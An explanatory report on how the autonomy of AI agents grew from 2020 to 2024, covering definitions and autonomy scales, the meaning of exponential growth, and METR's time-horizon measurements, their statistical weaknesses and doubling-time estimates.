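# The autonomy of AI agents from 2020 to 2024, and whether its growth after 2022 was exponential

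## What autonomy means for an AI agent and what would count as exponential growth

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop with software tools, so it can take several actions towards a goal instead of giving one reply. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Between 2020 and 2024, AI agents went from barely existing to completing software tasks that take a skilled person many minutes, and accounts of the period often call this growth exponential. Exponential growth has an exact mathematical meaning, but researchers use "autonomy" in several senses, so whether autonomy grew exponentially depends on which sense they measure and in what units.

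*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a system that runs in a loop, in which the model plans a next step, acts through its tools, observes what happened, and starts again. An agent fixing a bug might read the error message, edit a file, run the tests, find that one still fails, and edit the file again. The model itself only produces text, so other software, called the scaffold, has to turn the words "run the tests" into an actual test run and feed the result back. The scaffold gives the model its tools, manages its memory and runs the loop. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "scaffolding" in roughly this broad sense, while Reid and colleagues use "harness" for only the part that runs the loop.

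Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no standard definition of "agent". OpenAI stresses the result ("systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf"), while Anthropic stresses that the model directs its own process and tool use. A chatbot that looks up one fact is an agent under a loose definition, but not under Reid and colleagues' definition, which requires a loop.

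OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, completed text. A user could ask it for code, but had to run the code, read the error and try again themselves. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and about two weeks later Significant Gravitas released *Auto-GPT*, an open-source program that fed GPT-4's output back to it and gave it web search and file storage so that it could work towards a goal the user typed in. It was clumsy and often repeated itself without making progress. By the end of 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet could operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard, and OpenAI's o1 worked through a long chain of reasoning before it answered. The way agents failed had also changed. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), a study from the evaluation organisation METR, compared unsuccessful runs by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and by o1. The agent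 kept repeating an action that had not worked in 12 of GPT-4's 31 failures, but in only 2 of o1's 32. o1's failures came on harder tasks, though it gave up too early in 16 runs, compared with 8 for GPT-4.

### Capability, permission and use

All of that concerns autonomous capability, which is what an agent can complete without human help when someone lets it try. Permitted autonomy is what a developer, deployer or user allows the agent to do without asking. Exercised autonomy is what agents do in actual use with no human involved.

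*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) gives the clearest example of how capability differs from permission. An agent may do well on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) but have to consult its user before each action. Such an agent has high capability and almost no permitted autonomy. A better model would make it more capable without changing what it is permitted to do.

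Auto-GPT's users could choose how many commands it ran without their approval, while the model and code stayed the same. By default, the program stopped after proposing each command. Typing "y" authorised that one command, and adding a number authorised that many in a row. "Continuous mode" removed the stops altogether, but the developer, Significant Gravitas, advised against using it and called it "potentially dangerous".

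A trend in one of these quantities therefore does not imply a trend in the others. If the capability of models doubled every year for four years while a company still required its staff to approve every action, capability would grow sixteenfold and permitted autonomy would not change. Conversely, an Auto-GPT user could switch in a second from authorizing one command to authorizing any number of them, with no change in what GPT-4 could do.

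Exercised autonomy can also change without any change in capability, because users change their habits. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracked how long Claude Code, the company's coding agent, worked before it stopped or a user interrupted it. The longest stretches nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, and they grew smoothly across model releases. If capability were the only cause, one would expect a jump at each release. This inference is loose because the product and its users were also changing, but it fits Anthropic's suggestion that experienced users had come to trust the tool and gave it more ambitious work.

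Companies also restrict capable agents on purpose. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) describes an agent at ExxonMobil that finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. Zheng, Dong and colleagues judged it able to carry out open-ended work from a goal alone, but the company has a person approve its consequential actions because a bad repair could corrupt other data downstream. The company could further limit the agent to making recommendations without reassessing what it can do.

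In their scheme, an agent may receive at most the level of freedom that matches its level of capability. This seems a sensible rule for a company, but it does not describe how people behave. Auto-GPT in continuous mode had complete freedom and limited ability, and no technical barrier prevented this. Feng and colleagues allow for a milder mismatch, in which a weak agent acts alone on simple, well-defined tasks.

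### Scales of autonomy

Several groups have tried to put autonomy on a scale. Feng and colleagues propose five levels of permitted autonomy, since they define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's designers mean it to operate without its user's involvement. To show that this is a matter of design, they keep the model, tools, computer and request the same and change only the user's role. The request is for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

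| Level | The user is | How the work proceeds | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | an operator | The user plans and does the research; the agent suggests searches and summarises reports | Direct everything; the agent acts only on request |
| 2 | a collaborator | User and agent share a plan and divide the tasks | Edit the plan, or take over the agent's part at any time |
| 3 | a consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and asks for preferences and expert advice | Comment, pause the agent and request changes, but perhaps not take over |
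| 4 | an approver | The agent works alone until it meets an obstacle, such as a login page, or a consequential action | Supply what is missing; approve or refuse |
| 5 | an observer | The agent produces the whole report by itself | Read the activity logs; press an emergency off-switch |

The "user" on this scale may be another AI agent. A level 2 agent that collaborates closely with a second agent could run for hours with no person involved, so a low level does not guarantee human oversight.

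An agent's level of autonomy is harder to measure than to describe. Feng and colleagues sketch a procedure in which the agent first attempts a set of tasks without help. If it falls short of some pass mark, a user steps in with approvals, then with advice, and so on down the levels until the agent passes, and that level becomes its rating. But an agent with a better model would need less help and so earn a higher rating, even if its designers hadn't changed when it must ask the user. The rating would therefore depend partly on capability, which the definition of autonomy was meant to exclude.

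*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by assessing an agent's code without running it. Its pilot covers applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for making agents, and scores five attributes as lower, middle or higher. Two attributes concern the agent's possible impact: which actions it can take (conversation only, a few preset tools, or any code it writes) and how well its environment confines it. The other three concern oversight: whether the interactions between agents follow a fixed course or can go on without limit, how often the agent consults a person, and whether anyone can see what it is doing. Much of the scoring depends on a few settings, such as AutoGen's setting for human input, which can be "always", "terminate" or "never".

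Three researchers scored ten applications. Eight of the ten got the highest score for actions, and seven got the highest score for not consulting the user. The raters' overall agreement was fair to good, at 0.64 on Fleiss' kappa, a statistic that is 0 when raters agree no more than expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Agreement varied a lot by attribute. It was 0.65 for the human's place in the loop but only 0.30 for actions, partly because developers add their own tools, which AutoGen's settings do not reveal. Cihon and colleagues also note that their scale cannot determine whether an agent that needs approval only after trying several ways of finding information is more autonomous than one that needs approval after every mouse click.

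Code inspection is safe, takes few resources, and might work across thousands of projects. But it cannot detect growth in capability, because switching the model an application calls, for example from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, changes none of the five scores.

### What exponential growth is

A quantity grows exponentially when it grows by the same percentage in every equal stretch of time. It then also has a constant doubling time, the time it takes to double. If *y*₀ is the starting value and *d* the doubling time, the value after time *t* is

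*y*(*t*) = *y*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*)

A quantity that grows 10% a month, for example, doubles in a little over seven months. Whether growth is exponential is independent of how fast it is, although in everyday speech "exponential" often just means "fast". Savings at 1% interest a year grow exponentially and take about seventy years to double.

Here are three quantities that all start at 1 and grow a great deal in six years:

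| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every year | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| Gains 10 every year | 1 | 11 | 21 | 31 | 41 | 51 | 61 |
| Follows the square numbers | 1 | 4 | 9 | 16 | 25 | 36 | 49 |

Only the top row is exponential. Growth in the middle row falls from 1,000% in the first year to about 20% in the last. The square numbers are harder to distinguish from exponential growth because their yearly gains increase (3, then 5, then 7) and the curve bends upwards on an ordinary chart, but their percentage growth falls from 300% to 36%. The rows are hard to tell apart from their values in years 0 and 6 alone, yet by year 10 they reach 1,024, 101 and 121.

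A logarithmic scale makes the test visible. On such a scale equal distances stand for equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 2 is as long as the step from 32 to 64. Taking logarithms of the formula above gives

log₂ *y*(*t*) = log₂ *y*₀ + *t*/*d*

which is the equation of a straight line. Exponential growth is straight on a logarithmic scale, slower growth bends downwards, and faster growth bends upwards. Two points can never settle the matter, because a straight line passes through any two points on either kind of scale. With noisy measurements it takes a good many more than three.

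### Why ranks and percentages cannot show it

The levels of autonomy fail this test whatever data is collected, because they are only ranks. Level 4 is above level 3, but the distance between them is undefined. One could relabel levels 1 to 5 as 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 without changing their order. An agent that climbed one level a year would then show linear growth under the old labels and exponential growth under the new ones, even though the agent itself would be the same.

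The steps between levels can also be very uneven. Feng and colleagues remark that if a level 4 agent could earn money on its own after one simple approval, its risks would be much like those of a level 5 agent that needs no approval. In an appendix, Cihon and colleagues set out a scale, drawn from METR's work, that grades agents by the length of task they can do. It rises from a few minutes to several minutes, then up to a few hours, a day at level 4, and a week or a month at level 5. If an agent rose one level each year, its level would grow linearly, but the length of task it could do would grow much faster.

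Even the number of levels is a matter of convenience. Zheng and colleagues chose five because that suited their company's reviews, and say that other organisations may prefer more or fewer. The schemes that Lassiter and Bent collect mostly have five, but the OECD's has four. All of these schemes have a top level, and an agent that reaches it cannot be rated higher however much it improves.

Differences between percentages have a meaningful size, and zero means zero, but no score can exceed 100%. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, leading models score over 90% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in subjects from chemistry to law. A score of 45% can double only once, to 90%. The curve has to flatten near the top, and the flattening may reflect only a lack of harder questions on the test. Kwa and colleagues note that benchmarks reach this point more and more quickly. The same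 limit applies to the share of sessions in which users let an agent run without approvals. Converting a percentage into a measure such as the odds of success removes the ceiling (90% becomes 9 to 1, and 99% becomes 99 to 1), but then the shape of the growth depends on the conversion.

An exponential claim needs a quantity with a true zero, so that "twice as much" is meaningful, and no ceiling, so that the doubling can continue. One could measure permitted autonomy by counting the commands an agent may run between approvals, but a switch from twenty commands to no limit, as in Auto-GPT's continuous mode, has no growth rate. One can measure exercised autonomy by timing how long agents run before they stop, as Anthropic did, but a faster model finishes the same work sooner, so that figure could fall while agents improve. For autonomous capability, Kwa and colleagues measured the length of a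 task by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. They then estimated each model's time horizon, which is the task length at which the model has a 50% chance of success.

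## How a model's time horizon is measured

METR estimates time horizons by giving the same software tasks to skilled people and to AI models. It bases the length of each task on how long the people take. METR's first set of estimates, TH1, came out in March 2025 and used 170 tasks. A revision in January 2026, TH1.1, used 228.

### Tasks and timings

Most of the longer tasks in TH1 come from HCAST, a suite of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity problems. METR used 97 of them, which take people between one minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench adds 7 machine learning research problems, each with a nominal length of eight hours. The remaining 66 tasks are Software Atomic Actions (SWAA), single steps that take between 1 and 30 seconds. Kwa and colleagues created these to measure older models. GPT-3 passed 65% of the SWAA tasks but failed every HCAST and RE-Bench task. Without SWAA,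 METR could have concluded only that GPT-3's horizon was very short.

| Human time | Example task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick the shell script out of four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a program that converts data to a new format, working out the rules from examples |
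| 8 hours | Make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster by writing code for a graphics processor |

For HCAST, METR timed professionals who had an average of about five years of relevant experience. They worked in the same computing environment as the agents while METR recorded their screens, and they earned bonuses for succeeding and for beating other people's times. METR's own staff did the SWAA tasks in a web application that stopped the clock as soon as they chose an answer. In total, people spent 2,529 hours on more than 800 attempts.

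A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, an average based on ratios instead of differences. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, which is twice the first time and half the second. The ordinary average would be two and a half hours. In a note by Thomas Kwa on the measure's limits, METR (2026) put the effect of this choice at about 25% on average.

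METR excluded failed attempts when measuring how long tasks take people, and only 286 of the 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded. It left out the failures because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length. But a person who works for five hours without finishing would probably need more than five hours, so accounting for failed attempts would make the measured lengths longer. METR had no usable human times for 21 HCAST tasks, so researchers estimated them from informal trial runs and similar tasks.

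RE-Bench works differently because its tasks have no natural finishing point. People tried to get the best score they could, and METR used the average score of those who spent seven to nine hours as the standard for an eight-hour task.

### Running and scoring the models

METR ran each model about eight times on each task. Most models used the same basic scaffold, which let them run commands until they submitted an answer or reached a usage limit. SWAA tasks have only one step, so for those METR simply prompted the model.

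Each run then counts as a pass or a fail. On HCAST the pass mark is the target score that the human participants had to reach, and on RE-Bench it is the seven-to-nine-hour average. Partial progress counts as failure, which matters most on the hardest tasks. When Kwa and colleagues gave partial credit instead, the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, rose from about one hour to nearly two. They think the higher figure overstates the horizon, because averaging half marks is easier than matching a skilled person half the time.

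### The success curve

METR next fits a curve to each model's results, which gives the model's chance of success at every task length:

*p* = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*))

Here *p* is the chance that the model succeeds and *t* is the time the task takes a human. For each model, the fit estimates *h*, the 50% time horizon, and β, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*x*)) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When a task's length equals the horizon, the two logarithms cancel, and the predicted chance of success is 50% because σ(0) = 0.5.

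The formula is easier to use when rearranged into odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

*p*/(1 − *p*) = (*h*/*t*)^β

METR first estimated a 50% horizon of 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and its curve had a β of about 1. With β at exactly 1, the odds are just the horizon divided by the task length:

| Human time of the task | Odds of success | Predicted chance |
|---|---|---|
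| 1 minute | 59 to 1 | 98% |
| 15 minutes | 3.9 to 1 | 80% |
| 59 minutes | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 hours | 0.25 to 1 | 20% |
| 8 hours | 0.12 to 1 | 11% |

If the model's horizon doubled and β stayed at 1, every figure in the middle column would double too. So if the horizon grew exponentially, the odds of success on any fixed task would also grow exponentially.

To find *h* and β, METR looks for the pair that makes the observed results most probable. It does this by maximising the log-likelihood

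*L* = Σ *w* [*S* log *p* + (1 − *S*) log(1 − *p*)]

where the sum runs over the tasks, *S* is the share of the model's runs that passed, and *w* is the task's weight. Some tasks are close variants of one another, and METR groups these into families. A task from a family of *n* gets a weight of 1/√*n*, so a family of sixteen counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

The method adapts item response theory, a set of techniques from educational testing. Examiners normally use it to estimate the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the students together, from the students' answers. METR instead fixes each task's difficulty in advance, based on the time people take to complete it. This lets METR calculate each model's result separately and express it in minutes, but it assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for models, which is only roughly true.

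### The 80% horizon

Half the time is not very reliable, so METR also reports the task length at which a model should succeed 80% of the time. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so the rearranged formula becomes (*h*/*t*)^β = 4. Solving for *t* gives

80% horizon = *h* × (1/4)^(1/β)

Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a β of about 1, so its 80% horizon is a quarter of its 59-minute 50% horizon, or about 15 minutes. The two horizons are closer together when the curve is steeper. A β of 2 would put the 80% horizon at half the 50% horizon, and a β of 0.5 would put it at a sixteenth. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons are generally a sixth to a quarter as long as 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β between about 0.8 and 1.

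The 50% and 80% horizons are both calculated from the same two fitted numbers. If a model gets better at very hard tasks, the fitted curve may become shallower, and the 80% horizon may fall even though the model does no worse on easier tasks. The 80% horizon has doubled at almost the same rate as the 50% horizon, but the formula guarantees this unless β drifts up or down over time. The agreement therefore mostly shows that the curves have kept a similar shape, and provides only limited confirmation of the 50% trend.

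The 80% figures are also less certain. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an outside reanalysis, put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon at about 0.8 minutes instead of 15. Its statistical model allowed tasks of equal length to differ in difficulty and calculated the chance of success on a random one. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent AI models. The statistician suspected that the gap arose because some task lengths were only estimates, and the reanalysis treated errors in those estimates as real differences in difficulty. Kwa also replied that METR's calculation already comes close to the random-task definition, since its fit includes every task of a given length, hard or easy.

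METR does not try to measure a 99% horizon. Kwa estimates that measuring one would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with almost no faulty ones. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, so every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

### What the number does not mean

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the task takes a person, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the organisation posts new estimates, this is partly because agents often write code in one go and need to look up less. A long run also isn't necessarily a long task, since an agent that solves a thousand one-hour maths problems has done a one-hour task a thousand times.

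A model's chance of success also varies among tasks about as long as its time horizon, rather than being 50% on each. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in TH1. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again may help on the tasks with mixed results, but not on those it always fails.

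The people METR timed were skilled but new to the task, more like freelancers than long-standing employees. Kwa and colleagues tested the effect of familiarity on five issues from one of METR's own code repositories, which they also gave to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. Contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the code's maintainers. The easiest issue for the maintainers needed only simple comments in ten files, which took them under five minutes. A contractor needed more than an hour and a half, and the models failed all 30 attempts. Overall, the contractors' times predicted the models' success reasonably well, but the maintainers' times did not. A one-hour horizon is therefore closer to an hour of a newcomer's work than to an hour of an expert's work on familiar code.

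Nearly all the tasks are software work with automatic scoring, so the estimate does not apply directly to fields such as law or to projects that depend on talking to colleagues.

### Why the trend is more certain than any one estimate

The 170 tasks are a sample of those METR might have chosen, and a different sample would have produced somewhat different horizons. METR estimates the size of this variation by bootstrapping. A computer draws task families at random from the real set, with some appearing more than once and others not at all. It draws tasks within each family and runs within each task in the same way, then recalculates the horizons. It repeats this 10,000 times, and the range that contains the middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval.

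Drawing whole families matters because a model that fails one variant of a task will often fail the others, so treating sixteen variants as independent evidence would make the interval too narrow.

The intervals for single models are wide, typically a factor of about two in each direction. In TH1, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 had an estimated horizon of 5.4 minutes, with an interval from 2.5 to 10.3. Kwa and colleagues got a narrower interval for the doubling time of the whole trend, about 19% either way.

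The trend is more certain than any single model's horizon because most measurement errors affect all the models in the same way. If the tasks METR chose are unusually easy for AI models given how long they take people, every model's measured horizon will be too long, perhaps by a factor of two. A model with a true horizon of 5 minutes will appear to have a horizon of 10 minutes, and one with a true horizon of 20 minutes will appear to have a horizon of 40, but they will still be two doublings apart. On a logarithmic chart, the error moves the whole line up without changing its slope.

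An error that grows with task length would change the slope. If METR's task lengths were right for short tasks but twice too long for the longest ones, the data would include one doubling that never happened. TH1 spans about ten doublings from GPT-2 in 2019 to o1, so one false doubling would make the doubling time 10% too short. Over a period with only three measured doublings, it would make the doubling time a third too short. Such errors would therefore distort the long-run trend much less than a comparison between, say, 2023 and 2024. Tom Cunningham, a colleague of Kwa's, has raised this problem for 2025, because most of the longest tasks lack human timings and a systematic error in their estimated lengths could make growth seem to speed up or slow down when it hadn't.

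The bootstrap would not detect such an error, because it treats every human time as exact.

### Faults that mainly affect later models

In March 2026, after a mistake was discovered in its code, METR published a note on how much its results depend on choices in the analysis. The program should have found the best curve by maximising the log-likelihood *L* alone, but until 3 March 2026 it in effect maximised 10*L* − β². Statisticians often add such a term, called regularization, on purpose to prevent extreme results. Here it favoured small values of β and made every curve slightly too shallow. Most tasks are easy for a strong model, and a curve that fits its high scores on those tasks but falls too slowly reaches 50% too far to the right. Correcting the mistake lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Earlier models' 50% horizons moved less, although their 80% horizons moved more.

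Another problem is that models sometimes fail very easy tasks, where the curve predicts near-certain success. Before weighting, a failure lowers *L* by 0.7 if the curve gives a 50% chance of success, but by 6.9 if it gives a 99.9% chance. A few failures on easy tasks can therefore make the fitted curve shallower, which again lengthens a strong model's 50% horizon and shortens its 80% horizon.

METR demonstrated this with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, by changing its results to a perfect score on all tasks under 15 minutes. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. No other model's 50% horizon fell much in this test, probably because Opus 4.6 was closest to the upper limit of the task set, where there are few longer tasks to constrain the curve.

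METR also tried eleven other ways of fitting the results. For Opus 4.6, the reasonable ones gave horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% and 2 at 80%, and for other models the differences were generally smaller. When METR left out one task family at a time and predicted the results on it, giving every model the same slope, β, predicted best. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) confirmed that a shared slope predicts better than METR's standard method, and found that a more flexible curve predicts better still. A shared slope would make every model's 80% horizon the same fraction of its 50% horizon, so the 80% figures would add no information about the trend.

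The human times are noisy. METR compared successful attempts by different people at the same task and found that about 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of three of the true length. For a one-hour task, that range is 20 minutes to three hours. If the errors are independent, the geometric mean of three attempts should fall within a factor of about 1.8 of the true length 80% of the time. Researchers' estimates are less accurate than a single timed attempt, with 80% of them within a factor of four.

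This noise probably makes the longest tasks look longer on average than they are, because the tasks with the longest recorded times likely include many whose lengths were overestimated. To estimate the effect of this bias on the horizons, METR added more noise to the data, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to a case with no noise. This suggested that the true 50% horizons of the best models might be about 30% shorter than the measured ones, though METR could not rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%. The effect on the 50% horizon was small for models before Claude Opus 4.5, which was released in late 2025. Capping all task lengths at eight hours gave a similar pattern, lowering the horizons of recent models by 10% to 15% and those of older models by less.

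Long tasks are scarce, and few of them have human timings. TH1 has 14 tasks of eight hours or more. TH1.1 has 31, but METR measured human times for only 5 of them, and none is longer than 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of all task lengths in TH1.1 come from expert judgement. METR now warns that it cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. A single group of tasks can also have a large effect on long horizons. Opus 4.6 did very well on the few RE-Bench problems, and leaving out the tasks that METR had made public, which include all of RE-Bench, cut its horizon by 40%. No model from 2020 to 2024 came near the 16-hour limit, since METR put even o1's horizon at about 39 minutes.

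### Faults that affect models of 2020 to 2024

The 80% horizons of earlier models are less reliable than their 50% horizons. The regularization mistake affected them more, and noise in the recorded human times has lowered 80% horizons for models of all periods. Some tasks take longer than their recorded times, so when a model fails one of them, it appears to have failed a short task. METR guesses that the 80% figures for recent models should be roughly 20% higher, with a range of 0% to 50%.

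The choice of tasks also affects the estimates for GPT-4. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which revised the set of tasks, the estimates for two 2023 versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The second fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, just below its old confidence interval. METR had also switched to new software for running the tests, but it thinks this had only a small effect and attributes most of the differences to the new tasks and to random variation between runs. Because the estimates for later models mostly rose, the revised set shows faster growth after 2023, even though many of the models are the same. METR considers the new set better but says it chose the tasks without a strict rule, so neither set necessarily represents software work in general.

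METR did not put the same effort into every model. It spent two to three weeks of an engineer's time improving o1's results, and about as much on the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024. Other models used the same scaffold with minor changes at most. o1 had struggled with the usual tools, so METR gave it a scaffold in which the model proposes six possible actions at each step, rates them all twice, and carries out the one with the highest average rating. With similar effort, GPT-4 might have done better than its estimate suggests. If so, some of the measured growth between 2023 and 2024 came from better scaffolding rather than better models, though nobody has measured how much.

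The estimates for models before GPT-4 depend almost entirely on SWAA. Some SWAA questions are multiple choice, and a model that guesses will get a quarter of those right. The longest SWAA tasks take 30 seconds and the shortest HCAST tasks take one minute, and success rates drop abruptly across this gap. The model that METR used to represent GPT-3.5 passed 95% of SWAA and 1% of HCAST, so its 50% point must lie somewhere around the gap, where METR has hardly any tasks with which to locate it precisely.

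Kwa accepts that SWAA is of lower quality than some other easy benchmarks, but argues that this hardly matters because the slope of the long-run trend is much the same whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds. That argument is reasonable for a trend fitted to a dozen or more models over six years, but weaker for a comparison of growth before and after 2022. The earlier part of the trend is based on only three models, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and the horizon estimates for all three depend on SWAA.

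The short SWAA tasks also take only one step each, with no tools to use and no mistakes to recover from, so GPT-3's horizon reflects how well it answered brief questions about software work. Estimates for GPT-4 and later models are the first to mainly reflect what a model can do as an agent.

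## What the estimates for models of 2020 to 2024 show

Between GPT-3 in May 2020 and o1 in December 2024, the longest time horizon among the models METR tested rose from about 9 seconds to about 41 minutes. This 277-fold increase amounts to roughly eight doublings, an average of one every 204 days. The growth was far from even, and how uneven it looks depends on the set of tasks.

The TH1 horizons and release dates below come from METR, as reproduced in *AI Doubling Rate*, a page of course material. The TH1.1 horizons also come from METR, and most are given to the nearest minute. The 95% confidence intervals in brackets come from METR's comparison of the two versions.

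| Model | Release date | TH1 horizon | TH1.1 horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 28 May 2020 | 8.9 seconds | not re-estimated |
| GPT-3.5 | 15 March 2022 | 36 seconds | not re-estimated |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 14 March 2023 | 5.4 minutes (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 minutes (1.6–6.9) |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 6 November 2023 | 8.5 minutes (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 minutes (1.6–7.5) |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 9.2 minutes (4.2–18.1) | 5–6 minutes |
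| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June) | 20 June 2024 | 18.7 minutes | 11 minutes |
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 22 minutes | 19 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October) | 22 October 2024 | 29.6 minutes | 20 minutes |
| o1 | 5 December 2024 | 41.1 minutes | 38 minutes |

Anthropic used the name Claude 3.5 Sonnet for two different models, and o1-preview was an early version of o1. Kwa and colleagues first reported a 50% horizon of 39 minutes for o1, and METR's later data give 41. The March 2023 GPT-4 had an 80% horizon of about one minute in TH1 and 37 seconds in TH1.1, while o1's was about 6 minutes in both.

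Every model in the table comes from OpenAI or Anthropic. METR warns that its estimates are not a complete record of the most capable models, because it has limited capacity and skips some releases.

### The models before GPT-4

METR has estimates for only two models from the first three years of the period, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and none for any model released between May 2020 and March 2022. These two estimates are consistent with either steady growth in horizons over those 22 months or a sudden jump near the end.

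METR did not test the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, because OpenAI had retired them. It used davinci-002 and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, respectively, which OpenAI released in 2023 to replace older models, but it plots their results at the originals' release dates. If davinci-002 is better than the GPT-3 of 2020 was, the first point is too high and growth since then was faster than the table shows, while if it is worse, growth was slower.

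The type of task also changes partway through the series. These are the shares of the SWAA and HCAST tasks that the models passed in TH1:

| Model | SWAA (1 to 30 seconds) | HCAST (1 minute to 30 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | 40% | counted as 0% |
| GPT-3 | 65% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 95% | 1% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 98% | 23% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 97% | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 30% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 100% | 38% |
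| o1 | 100% | 54% |

GPT-2 could not take in enough text at once to work in METR's scaffold, so METR entered zeros for it on the longer tasks. Leaving out those zeros barely changed the results.

The biggest jump in the series, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, coincides with the switch from SWAA to HCAST as the main source of information. The horizon rose ninefold in a year, from 36 seconds to 5.4 minutes, a doubling time of about 115 days. Between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, the doubling time was about 323 days.

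The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 matters for whether growth sped up after 2022. The time horizon doubled about six times from GPT-3.5 in March 2022 to o1, and slightly more than three of those doublings came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The HCAST scores confirm that GPT-4 was a large improvement, but the size of the increase in minutes is uncertain because METR could not estimate GPT-3.5's horizon precisely. With TH1.1's lower estimate for GPT-4, the increase is sixfold instead of ninefold.

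### Doubling times and their windows

METR estimates the doubling time by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of each frontier model's horizon against its release date. For models from GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, the doubling time was 212 days, with a 95% interval from 171 to 249. This is the source of the widely quoted "seven months". For models from 2023 onwards, using only the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, the doubling time was 191 days. For models released in 2024 alone, it was about 104 days.

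The estimates imply large differences in yearly growth. Horizons become 3.3 times as long each year if they double every 212 days, 3.8 times as long if they double every 191 days, and more than 11 times as long if they double every 104 days.

A few models can change these estimates. A later revision of the METR paper, which also covers OpenAI's o3 (released in April 2025), gives a doubling time of 207 days instead of 212 for the full period, and 172 days instead of 191 for models from 2023 onwards. Estimates for shorter periods are even more sensitive to individual models. Kwa and colleagues report low confidence in the trend for 2024 and early 2025 because it rests on only seven frontier models, and they could not tell whether the apparent speed-up was noise.

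The 2024 window also starts at a low point. Its first frontier model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, was released in March 2024 and has a TH1 horizon of 6.4 minutes, shorter than the 8.5 minutes of the November 2023 version of GPT-4. A line that starts there and ends at o1 will be steeper than one that starts a few months earlier.

### Running the later trend backwards

Before METR estimated a six-year trend, it did exploratory work in which it measured nine models from 2023 and 2024 on HCAST and RE-Bench and found that their horizons doubled about every six months. The uncertainty was very wide because only two of the models dated from 2023, and the 2024 models alone suggested a doubling time nearer three months. METR did not trust either figure enough to extrapolate from it, so it created SWAA to check whether the later trend, extended into the past, matched older models.

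To avoid picking short tasks for the check that would produce the answer they expected, METR's staff wrote all 71 candidate tasks before seeing any model attempt them, and developed the prompt on a separate set. They then dropped five tasks because more than one person had failed each.

METR found that the older models fell close to the trend line extended back from the later models. The doubling time was 212 days across all the models and 191 days for the later ones alone, a difference within the margin of error.

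A rough version of the check is easy to do by hand. If a model has a horizon *h* and horizons double every *d* days, a frontier model released *n* days earlier should have had a horizon of

*h* × 2^(−*n*/*d*)

GPT-3 came out 1,020 days before GPT-4. At 191 days per doubling, that is 5.3 doublings, so GPT-3's horizon should be 5.4 minutes divided by about 40, or 8 seconds. METR measured 8.9 seconds. GPT-3.5 fits less well, with a predicted horizon of 86 seconds and a measured one of 36. (METR's fitted line need not pass exactly through GPT-4's estimate, so its own predictions differ a little.)

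The 104-day trend fails the same check. It implies a horizon of about a third of a second for GPT-3, which is about 25 times shorter than the estimate. Horizons therefore cannot have been growing at that pace since 2020, even if they did in 2024.

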